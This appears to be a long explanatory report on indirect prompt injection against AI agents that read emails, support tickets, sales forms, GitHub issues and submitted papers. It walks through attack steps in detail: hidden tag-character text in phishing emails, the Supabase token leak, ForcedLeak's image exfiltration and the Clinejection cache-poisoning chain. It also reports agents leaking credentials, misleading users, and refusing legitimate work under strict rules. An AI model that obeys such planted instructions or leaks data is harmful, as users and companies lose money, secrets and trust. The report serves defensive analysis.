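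The rule is harder to apply when a task needs both kinds of source. An employee might ask whether a supplier's latest offer fits the department's budget. To answer, Copilot has to read both the supplier's email and the internal budget. The employee has agreed to that, but not to Copilot following an instruction in the email to copy the budget into a web address. To allow the reading but block the copying, Copilot would again need a reliable way to tell where each instruction came from. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'".

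A rule about scope also doesn't stop attacks that need no private data, such as those in emails that criminals sent in October 2026.

### Phishing emails with two readers

On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails aimed at both a person and an AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like ordinary internal correspondence. The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on sender reputation.

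The email had a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, with the password in the message. Security software often cannot inspect such files. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen passwords or malicious software. The email also contained hidden text for the assistant to read. As a result, the assistant might describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox, and a recipient who had ignored it might go back and open it. The summary could be more persuasive than the email itself because it comes from a tool the recipient trusts.

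Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the summarising assistant to include a false priority item about a change to a supplier's payment details. This could lead an employee to send money to the attacker. The assistant doesn't need tools or access to private files for this attack, because it only has to write a misleading summary.

Sublime Security saw a more ambitious version on October 22. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its October 26 report on the campaign, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the details. The emails contained invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. The senders posed as the target company's chief executive or a co-founder,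 included a fake chain of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

The emails also contained an invisible instruction to forward the message and its PDF to an address on the target company's own domain that was made to look like accounts payable. If an agent had forwarded the invoice, the payments team could have received it from the controller's own account and might have assumed that the controller had approved it. A defence that watches for data leaving the company would not have detected this, because the attacker was not trying to extract anything.

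The attackers hid this instruction by formatting it as tiny white text in a space with no height or width, and by writing it in Unicode tag characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes tag characters that correspond to ordinary letters and symbols but do not appear on screen. A model may still read the hidden text.

Sublime tried the message on several models. Trent reports that some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. He does not mention any model forwarding the email, but he also does not say whether the models had a tool for doing so.

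These reports show that criminals are writing emails aimed at AI assistants, but not that the method works. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was, and Trent gives no count for Sublime's. Neither describes a company whose agent followed the hidden instructions. Both security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise such attacks. Still, more such emails seem likely. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way, and an attacker already sending a fraudulent invoice can add a hidden sentence with almost no extra effort.

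### Hidden text aimed at filters

Until recently, criminals mostly used hidden text against security filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real attacks tried to make AI security tools judge an email harmless. Like the comment filter in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, such a tool can do harm just by giving the wrong verdict.

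SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example from September 6, 2025, an email presented as containing an invoice from Booking.com. Its invisible text included an instruction to classify the message as benign. It also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check an email's language.

Other attackers hide text that contains no instructions. Sublime Security found phishing emails with hidden passages copied from a genuine newsletter that had previously got past spam filters. The company also calls this indirect prompt injection, although the copied text only makes the message as a whole look more innocent. Sublime writes that whether this works depends on how much harmless text there is and how strong the other warning signs are. Its own product caught the message because of signs such as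 urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender.

Some phishing emails use invisible text to get past filters rather than to instruct a language model. Microsoft (2026) began searching emails for tag characters to find hidden instructions for AI. The first version of the search also matched the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain these characters. After Microsoft refined the search, the number of matches rose sharply on February 9, 2026. The new matches were phishing emails on financial themes that used the characters to get past filters. Counts of emails with invisible text will therefore overstate how many attacks target assistants.

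### What removing hidden text can and cannot do

Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an email reaches an AI system, and Trent gives similar advice. An ordinary program can do much of this without judging what the text means, by deleting comments in the email's code, text formatted to be invisible, tag characters, and zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. This usually removes little that matters, because people rarely need an assistant to read words they can't see themselves. Removing every tag character would turn the Welsh flag emoji into a plain flag, but few users would mind if that happened only in the assistant's copy.

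This would probably have defeated the hidden text in Sublime's invoice emails, because the agent would have received roughly what the financial controller saw, with no instruction to forward anything. Attackers would also have to put their instructions where a person might notice them.

EchoLeak's instructions got through because the researchers wrote them like a normal request to an employee. They did not depend on invisible characters, so a program that removed hidden text could have left every word in place. Being visible would not have made the employee notice them either, since Copilot retrieved the email without the employee having to open it.

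An attacker can also deceive an assistant without giving it any instructions. In September 2026, Ahmed's *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* reported on an attack that used an invented conversation. Such an attack can work because an assistant that summarises a thread has to rely on the content of the messages. Sublime's invoice emails also contained an invented thread, in visible text. Even if a filter had removed the invisible instruction, an assistant could still have summarised the fraudulent email accurately and told the controller that the chief executive wanted the invoice paid before the discount expired. Security researchers call this a data-only attack, because it supplies false information and leaves the assistant to act on it.

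A filter could not simply delete visible requests either. "Please forward this invoice to accounts payable" is a normal request from a colleague or supplier, and finding such requests is one of the main reasons to use an email assistant. As with Miggo's invite, the agent cannot tell from the wording alone whether it should act on the request.

For this reason, Barracuda and Trent also recommend limits on what happens after the agent has read the email. Trent considers an agent that can only summarise and draft less risky than one that can forward messages or start payments. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. But the person who approves a payment needs evidence from outside the inbox, because the invoice, the thread and the assistant's summary may all come from the same attacker. Trent recommends calling back to verify the request. For that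 to help, the caller should use a phone number the company already had on file, not one from the email.

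## Support tickets: agents that read customer messages

A support desk exists to hear from strangers, and nearly every message it receives asks for something. It therefore can't treat an unexpected message from a stranger as suspicious in the way an employee can. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated two attacks on agents that read such messages and had wide access to a company's data. In one, a support ticket made a coding assistant copy secret tokens out of a database. In the other, text submitted through a public sales form made a Salesforce agent leak the details of potential customers.

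### The Supabase demonstration

General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, built the first attack around Supabase, a service that hosts databases for apps. Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, can connect to a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. A developer can then ask about the data in plain English, and the assistant writes the queries in SQL, the language that databases use.

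The scenario was a company that kept its support tickets in such a database. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an account by a firm that sells access controls for agents, describes three levels of access:

| Who | Database role | What the role allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | anon | Creating a ticket and adding messages to it |
| Support worker | support | Reading and answering tickets, but not opening sensitive tables |
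| Developer's assistant | service_role | Reading and changing any table |

The attack then took five steps.

1. The attacker filed a ticket through the public support form. The message included an instruction for Cursor's assistant to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asked the assistant to show the latest ticket.
3. The assistant fetched the ticket's messages, which brought the instruction into its context.
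4. It wrote and ran two queries. The first read every row of the private table, and the second inserted the results into the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker refreshed the ticket page and read the tokens.

Software uses integration tokens to sign in to other services, so someone who steals them may be able to reach a company's accounts on those services.

The attacker used the ticket system both to send instructions to the agent and to get data out. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack needed no web address, because the company writes back to the customer in the support thread. Miggo's later attack on Gemini used a shared calendar event in much the same way.

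General Analysis constructed this demonstration, choosing the assistant's level of access and putting the tokens in the same database as the tickets. That September, Supabase wrote that no customer had reported losing data this way.

### Row-level security and the developer's key

Supabase's databases have a protection called row-level security, meant to stop one customer from reading another's data. A developer writes a rule for a table, and the database checks it against every row a query touches. For a table of tickets, the rule might let customers see only the rows with their own customer number. A customer who asks for every ticket will then get only their own, even if a programmer forgot to add that restriction to the website.

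The database applies rules based on the role that sends the query. Supabase also issues a key for the service_role, which skips the rules so that a company's own software can do administrative work. Cursor's assistant connected with that key, so the database treated its request for the tokens as an administrator's and could not detect that the request had originated in a customer's ticket.

General Analysis, as quoted by Willison, wrote that the assistant's access "bypasses all row-level security". Supabase replied that MCP does not bypass the rules, which "remain fully enforced", although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database followed its settings and those settings exempted the assistant from the rules.

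The same message would have had no effect if sent to the human support worker, whose role could not open the table of tokens. An assistant connected with the support role could not have opened it either, even if it had followed the ticket's instructions exactly. The over-privileged key is therefore the easiest part of the setup to fix, but a key with fewer privileges would only have reduced the damage. The support role can read other customers' tickets and write replies, so an attacker could still have tried to get someone else's complaint copied into their own thread.

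### Supabase's reply

Supabase first tried to make the assistant less likely to obey instructions in the data it read. In July 2025, one of the company's engineers listed the changes on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Supabase had begun recommending read-only access in its documentation. It had also wrapped every query result in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside it, and had written tests to check that weaker models would resist. The engineer reported that the published attacks had stopped working, but gave no success rates and called prompt injection "generally an unsolved problem".

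Supabase gave a fuller answer on September 16 in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). Its section "Where We Got It Wrong" reports that the wrapping, and experiments with classifiers to detect dangerous content, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The post attributes the problem to how language models interact with tools in general, so no setting in Supabase's own software could remove it.

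The post's main advice to developers was never to connect an agent to production data, meaning a business's live data, and to use a separate test database or one with the personal details disguised. The writer initially wanted to argue that General Analysis's setup was unrealistic, but then accepted that many people who build apps by instructing an AI have only one database and work on it directly.

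Supabase's documentation for the connector, *Model context protocol (MCP)*, now uses a malicious support ticket as its example of the risk. It recommends read-only mode for anyone who must connect to real data. In this mode the database runs the assistant's queries as a user who cannot change anything, so the second query in the attack would have failed and the tokens would not have been written to the ticket. Willison made the same point in July, but he still saw an "enormous risk" in read-only access. The assistant can read the secrets, and it may have another tool that can send them out.

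Supabase also advises developers to keep manual approval on, so that Cursor asks before each tool call. In the demonstration, a developer who had only asked to see a ticket would have had a good chance of noticing a query for a table of tokens. But the September post warns that people get tired of approving requests, and that an attacker may be able to push the suspicious part of a request off the screen.

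On October 3, 2025, Supabase opened a hosted version of the connector, which let developers link a database to ChatGPT or Claude with a single web address. As of July 2026, Supabase recommended read-only mode "by default", but it still had to be set in that address. The company's dashboard fills in the recommended options, while someone who types the plain address gets a connection that can write. In August, Supabase (2026) added central access management for larger customers, which limits each employee's assistant to the projects and permissions that the employee already has. This would stop a support worker's assistant from acting as an administrator, but it would do less for a developer who is entitled to read the tokens, like the one in the demonstration.

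All this advice suits a developer building a ticket system, but it is much harder to follow for a company that wants an agent to work on its support desk. Real tickets are production data, so an agent without access to production data could not help customers, and one with read-only access could not post replies.

### Two contexts with ordinary code between them

Several programmers in the Hacker News discussion thought Supabase had put its defense in the wrong place. One of them, tptacek, compared the wrapping text to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full trust, which he thought had never worked. He proposed using one model context to read the tickets and another to operate the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce fixed rules.

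If the demonstration had used this design, the first model would have read the attacker's message but had no database tool. It might have passed on a ticket number and a category such as "billing". The code would have checked that the ticket number was numeric and that the category was on a list, and the second model would have queried the database without seeing the customer's words. tptacek acknowledged that Cursor could not work this way because it had only one context, and he concluded that nobody should connect Cursor to a production database.

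The code between the models can easily check a ticket number, but many tickets do not fit into a form. A customer might write that the export button fails only for invoices with two currencies, and whoever investigates will need that sentence. If the code passes it on, the second model is again reading a stranger's text. In its September post, Supabase refers developers who run their own models to CaMeL, a more developed design for separating the model that reads from the model that acts.

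### ForcedLeak: a public form in Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales prospects, along with Agentforce, a platform for building agents that use those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form for potential buyers on its website. Each submission becomes a "lead", a record of a possible customer.

Noma Security found that attackers could use the form to steal other people's records. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

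The researchers looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. Most fields, such as name and company, accepted only 40 to 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000. In it they put a list of four requests, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *ForcedLeak*. The first two were harmless, including a question about mixing colours. The third asked for the leads' email addresses, and the fourth asked for an image whose web address would contain the answer. The list had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the new lead in the ordinary way, and the agent then carried out the listed requests along with the employee's.

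The Supabase attacker could read the stolen tokens in the ticket, but someone who fills in a sales form normally never sees the record it creates. Noma's researchers therefore needed another way to get the data out, and they used an image, as Aim had done with EchoLeak. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but its list of approved sites included a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire. The researchers bought the domain for $5, and the browser sent the addresses to their server.

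Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its list. It also began checking the web addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones. The company said this protected against data leaks "after a successful prompt injection", so the check was designed for an agent that had already obeyed the attacker. Ravia, whose team had found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack and that more would follow in other popular agents.

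On August 25, between Noma's report and the public disclosure, Salesforce made another change because of prompt injection. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) lists eight standard actions that would now need a person's confirmation, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and adding a comment to a case (Salesforce's term for a support ticket). In the Supabase demonstration, the data got out through a comment on a ticket, which the check on web addresses would not have covered.

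### When the reply is the exit

The check on web addresses did not cover email either. In April 2026, Capsule Security reported an attack it called PipeLeak, which also began with a public lead form in Agentforce. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how the agent looked up lead records in bulk and emailed them to the attacker. Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data was sent anyway.

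Salesforce at first called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could require human approval. Capsule objected that requiring approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Claw Times, citing the technology site VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce then fixed the specific scenario and turned on confirmation by default for actions that send email. But according to Adversa AI's August 2026 assessment, *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, actions that customers build themselves can still send email without confirmation unless someone turns it on.

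Capsule's objection is stronger for support than for sales. A salesperson who asks for a summary of a lead rarely needs the agent to email anyone, so a confirmation step adds little work. A support agent may send replies all day, and approving a simple reply may take a person about as much work as writing it.

When an agent's job is to reply to messages, an attacker can sometimes steal data just by emailing it. Zenity Labs tested this on a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had promoted as an example of what Copilot Studio could do, connected to a Salesforce database. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the researchers emailed the agent an instruction to send them the customer records, and that it did. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose writer is generally wary of hype in security reports, called the result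 "sobering". No real customer's data leaked, because the target was a replica. But a rule that let the agent write only to the person who had contacted it would not have prevented the theft, because that person was the attacker.

### Requests that the agent should follow

Unlike some senders of calendar invites and emails, customers who write to a support agent nearly always want it to do something, such as change an address, look up an order or send a refund. If developers trained the agent to ignore every request in a ticket, it would ignore genuine customers as well as attackers. The *Model Spec*'s rule that quoted text has no authority is awkward here because the company deployed the agent to act on what customers write.

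An agent that handles support tickets has to judge whether each customer is entitled to what they ask for. Researchers at the security company Tenable tested that judgment with a travel-booking agent they had built in Copilot Studio using invented customer data. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that they got it to reveal other customers' credit card details and cut the price of a trip to $0. Customers may properly ask such an agent to change a booking, but this agent's permission to edit bookings also let it change the price.

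Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits whatever the model outputs. Salesforce's guide *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to verify the customer's identity, for example with a one-time password, and then restrict each action to that customer's data. An instruction to fetch everyone's records would then return only the sender's own, so the email to Zenity's attacker would have contained only the attacker's data.

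Another Hacker News commenter, vidarh, put the principle more generally, saying that once an agent has read a user's text, it should be able to do only what both the agent and that user are allowed to do. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant would have dropped to the customer's level of access when it opened the ticket, and row-level security would have protected the tokens. This rule is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. It also avoids the hard problem of working out which sentence caused which action, because the limit applies to everything the agent does after reading the ticket.

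A customer who has verified their identity can still falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, and an agent that can issue refunds may believe them. Support desks dealt with such claims long before AI, and a limit on the size of automatic refunds works as well on an agent as on a new employee.

The rule also becomes too strict when an employee asks about many customers at once, such as when a support manager wants the week's most common complaints or a salesperson wants the ten most promising leads. The agent has to read messages from hundreds of strangers together, none of whom is allowed to see the others' messages. Vidarh suggested handling each piece of text in a separate context and passing on only heavily cleaned data, but expected that to be "hell to get right". A company could also give the manager a separate agent that can read tickets but cannot reply to customers, open other tables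 or load outside images. A ticket could still distort that agent's report, but the ticket's author would have far fewer ways to get other customers' messages.

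## Bug reports and pull requests: coding agents on GitHub

Public software projects also collect text from strangers, and the agents that read it can often run commands. On February 17, 2026, someone published an altered release of Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of users. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that release also got a second program they hadn't asked for. The attacker probably gained publishing access by tricking the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports.

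### Agents that start when a stranger posts

Cline's developers share their code on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. On a public project, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is usually a bug report, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Maintainers decide what to do with each one, and some use an AI agent to label new issues, find duplicates, answer questions or review proposed changes.

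These agents often run in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a prepared list of steps, called a workflow, when a chosen event occurs. If that event is a new issue, an attacker can start the agent by posting one. In the attacks on Gemini and Copilot, by contrast, the attacker's text took effect only after the victim asked a question. A workflow runs on a temporary machine and may have access to secrets, such as a token for publishing releases or the API key for the model.

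Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI. Their software checks whether text from issues, pull requests and comments can reach an agent, and whether anything prevents a stranger from starting the job. They confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, 343 of them previously unknown. The results show that many projects have left this route open, though the software does not measure how often a model would obey the text.

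### From an issue title to the release tokens

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude on each new issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow was unsafe because any GitHub user could start it, it pasted the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run any command on the temporary machine that ran the workflow.

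The job's official permissions were modest. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only valuable secret it exposed directly was the key for Claude. Khan worked out how an attacker could nevertheless get from this job to the tokens for publishing Cline:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a software package before it continues.
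2. Claude installs the package. Installation automatically runs a script written by the attacker, which Claude has no chance to inspect.
3. The script fills the project's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, until GitHub deletes the older entries. It then puts tampered files in their place.
4. Overnight, a separate workflow that publishes test versions of Cline loads the tampered files, which send its publishing tokens to the attacker.
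5. The attacker uses a token to publish an altered version of Cline.

The tokens in step 4 were meant for test versions, but they also worked for ordinary releases. Two of the stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, the JavaScript package registry, Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

Khan tested only the first part of this chain. He copied Cline's code repository, ran the workflow there with his own key, and found that Claude executed the command in every attempt, though he does not say how many attempts he made. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's public workflow files and on a cache-poisoning tool that he had written and used successfully elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes him as saying that he did not conduct overt testing on Cline's own repository.

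Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026 and followed up three times without getting an answer. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The company later told him its response time had been "unacceptable".

### What the attacker did

By then someone else had found the flaw. Michael Bargury reconstructed the events from a public archive of GitHub activity, using an AI investigation tool. His report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), traces the attack to an issue opened in Cline's real repository on January 28, with an injected instruction in its title. The account that opened it had a name closely resembling that of GitHub's own automation. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

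Khan's test copy was public, so anyone watching his activity could have read his trial issues. Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the method from those issues, 12 days before Khan published it.

Other evidence also suggests this. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's overnight publishing jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a trace of his own tool. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working credentials for Cline, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline says it had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens because the page did not list the exposed one.

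Someone used that token at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17 to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records one change, a line that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as deprecated seven minutes later.

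The injected issue and the altered release are well documented, but the theft that connects them is an inference. Bargury could not recover the scripts the attacker ran, and Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw. The timing, the failed jobs and the anonymous email make theft by far the most likely explanation.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Automated build systems download packages too, so this is not a count of affected people. The AI Incident Database quotes another security company's estimate that the package had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The altered version therefore seems to have been downloaded about as often as the package normally is in that time. Khan's warning about five million installations referred mainly to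 Cline's editor extensions, which Cline says the attack did not affect.

The advisory rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Bargury thinks the rating should be as high as possible. Likhith also considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent, since it is designed to have broad access to a computer's files and terminal. The low rating is reasonable for the harm that followed, but it depends on the attacker's choice of program. The attacker could have used the same token to publish software that stole passwords.

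### A private repository and three vendors' agents

An attacker can do damage without a shell. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to GitHub through MCP, the standard that also linked Cursor to Supabase's databases. A malicious issue in a public repository made the agent leak data from private ones (Nakibly and Babo, 2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*).

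The leak required the agent to have access to both the public and the private repositories. A token limited to the public project would have prevented it. But a developer who works on several projects would then need a separate token for each, and could not ask the agent to compare a public bug with private code.

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan published a broader set of attacks called "Comment and Control". He and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University took credentials from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The table combines Guan's account, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), with SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

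| Agent | Where the text was | What the researchers got | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The key for Claude and a GitHub token, posted as a "security finding" | Rated it critical, blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | The key for Gemini, posted publicly | Added protective instructions to the prompt and paid $1,337 |
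| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, placed in a pull request | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

The vendors didn't deny that the attacks worked, but they disagreed about what kind of problem this was. Anthropic gave the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, yet said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after he used Copilot's own code to show that its designers had tried to prevent this kind of theft.

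GitHub had added three protections around the model. One removed secrets from the environment where Copilot ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them. Another scanned Copilot's changes for tokens but missed encoded ones. The third, a firewall, limited which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, where Copilot posts its work. The stolen credentials got out through an ordinary pull request, much as Supabase's tokens had got out through a reply to a support ticket.

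Guan doubts that the other two vendors' changes go far enough. The command that Anthropic blocked is only one way to read the secrets, and Google's extra instructions left Gemini with the same tools. He did not try a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so he bases his criticism of it on its design, not on a test.

### A useful bug report contains commands

Maintainers usually want a bug report to list the steps that reproduce the fault, including commands to run, packages to install and settings to change. An agent investigating the bug has to follow some of those steps. The malicious issue title in Cline's repository described a performance problem and named a package to install, as a real report might. An issue, like a customer's support ticket, is a request for action, but with an issue that action may be running code.

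Nakibly and Babo found that attacks are hard to identify by their wording. They searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing known tools and repository owners, they read the remaining 123 candidates and judged 116 to be false alarms. Of these, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. A filter that blocked such phrases would therefore block some reports from people trying to warn the project.

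They then looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. Among about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, they found 43 attacks on other people's agents. That is very few, but the search left out visible text like Cline's issue title. More than half of the attacks targeted a project's own triage, review or automation agent. About one in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied it.

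When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once the researchers had removed the hidden comments. Removing them causes a problem on GitHub that it doesn't cause in email, because many projects now use hidden comments to pass notes between their own agents. Such notes made up two thirds of the hidden comments the researchers found in issues, pull requests and comments. The notes are also risky, because anyone who can comment can forge one. In ten projects, the notes recorded approvals or skipped checks.

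Where the text appears also affects whether an agent obeys it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested identical malicious instructions in a debugging file, in a log, and in the error message that a program returned when the agent ran it. GPT-5.4-mini followed them in 8.9% of trials when they were in the debugging file, 35.6% when they were in the log, and 93.3% when they were in the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. The experiment concerned software controlled by a malicious colleague, not public issues, and newer models may do better. But it suggests that agents are most likely to follow text that looks like the answer to a problem they are trying to solve. A public issue can lead an agent to run a program that prints such a message.

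Fu and colleagues also tried warning the agents. General warnings did little. Explicit rules against certain operations stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse a substantial amount of legitimate work.

Pull requests can also change the files that tell an agent how to behave in a project. In *GitInject*, Isbarov and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran attacks in real GitHub workflows that used agents from four AI providers. In the most serious attacks, the workflow loaded settings files from a pull request that nobody had accepted, and the agent treated them as its operator's instructions. A workflow could avoid this by loading these files only from the project's approved code. This would cause little inconvenience, except when someone wants to test a change to the settings.

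### What the obvious fixes cost

A project could run its agent only for known contributors. GitHub records each account's role, so the workflow can check it before the model reads anything. This check would have stopped a stranger from starting Cline's triage job. But many bug reports come from people who have never contributed, and the agent was meant to sort those reports. A maintainer would have to read each newcomer's issue and start the agent by hand, which would take up much of the time the agent saved.

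The check is also less common than it should be. Wang and colleagues looked at 1,033 ready-made components for adding AI to workflows and found that only 21 had a setting to control who could start them. Cline's component had one, but the maintainers had set it to allow everyone.

The text can still be dangerous when a person starts the agent by hand. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent but could not see the instruction hidden in it. Developers also cannot rely on the model to check who wrote what. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes a test in which a developer asks an agent to apply only a fix suggested by a maintainer. The attacker posted a comment that included a fake second comment under a maintainer's name. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted the fake comment as real, asked the developer for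 approval, and then ran the attacker's command. The explanation they gave the developer repeated the false claim that a maintainer had recommended it.

Keeping secrets out of the job limits what an attacker can steal directly. GitHub already does this by default when a pull request comes from someone else's copy of a project. But an AI agent usually needs a key to reach its model and a token to post its answer. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan describes the agent's need for secrets and its need for strangers' text as "in direct conflict". A maintainer could keep the key in a separate service that passes requests to the model, but volunteers would then have more software to run.

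Cline's case also shows that the triage job can be dangerous without holding the most valuable secrets, because it shared a cache with a job that held them. Khan recommends that publishing jobs use no cache, which makes each release a few minutes slower. He also recommends publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials. A stolen test token could then no longer alter the main product, though users who want test versions would have to install a different package.

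Read-only permissions don't make an agent safe unless its tools are restricted too. Cline's agent could not change the project's code on GitHub, but it could run commands on the temporary machine, which was enough for an attack. Khan would let a triage agent read files and make a few necessary calls to GitHub, but not run a shell or edit anything. Such an agent could still sort issues and suggest where a fault might be, but maintainers would have to reproduce bugs and test fixes themselves or move that work to a more isolated machine.

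The narrowest design lets the agent choose only from a fixed list of labels. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow close to this in OpenAI's Codex repository, where the agent reads an issue's title and body and returns labels, and a separate job applies them. If the agent has no other tools, and ordinary code rejects any label not on the list, an injected instruction can do little more than get an issue mislabelled. An attacker might still get a serious security report marked as a duplicate, so that nobody reads it for weeks.

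With this design, the agent can't ask a reporter for a missing version number or explain a workaround, but that matters little for simple sorting. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. It instructed an agent that detected duplicate bug reports to use its shell to expose an access token. Comparing bug reports doesn't require a shell, and the agent could have returned a list of issue numbers for ordinary code to check.

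Reproducing a bug is different because the agent has to run what the stranger supplied. A project could do this on a disposable machine with no secrets, no shared cache and very limited internet access, and have the agent send its findings to a maintainer. The agent then couldn't reproduce some bugs, such as a failure to log in to an outside service. The maintainer would also have to treat the findings with caution, since the reporter's text could have influenced them.

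## Reviews, papers and job applications: text submitted to be judged

A bug-sorting agent that can only choose a label can do little harm. Some other AI features also produce only a judgment, but in their case the judgment is what an attacker wants to change. Online shops can use language models to summarise product reviews, employers to screen résumés, and advertising platforms to check adverts. Researchers also use them to referee one another's papers, often against the rules. In July 2025, reporters found that some researchers had put hidden instructions in their papers telling AI referees to praise the work.

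### Why the attacker needs no tools

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a program that reads customers' reviews of products such as toasters and summarises each product's benefits and drawbacks. The program cannot buy anything or change records, but an attacker could still put an instruction in a review to make it favour one toaster or discredit another, and shoppers might then choose the wrong one. Limiting the agent's tools would not help here, just as it would not prevent a misleading email summary.

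Most people who send a calendar invite or report a bug have nothing to gain from misleading the software that reads it, but everyone who submits a paper, a résumé or an advert wants a favourable verdict. A small change may be enough, such as one extra point for a paper that would otherwise just miss acceptance. Honest authors also try to impress the agent, so it cannot treat such attempts as a sign of an attack. Researchers and job applicants submit text under their own names, so a conference or an employer can punish the ones it catches, but the writer of a fake product review is much harder to find.

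### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to assess a paper before accepting it, a process called peer review. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The papers, mostly in computer science, had lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. The instructions were in white text or extremely small type, much like those in the phishing emails.

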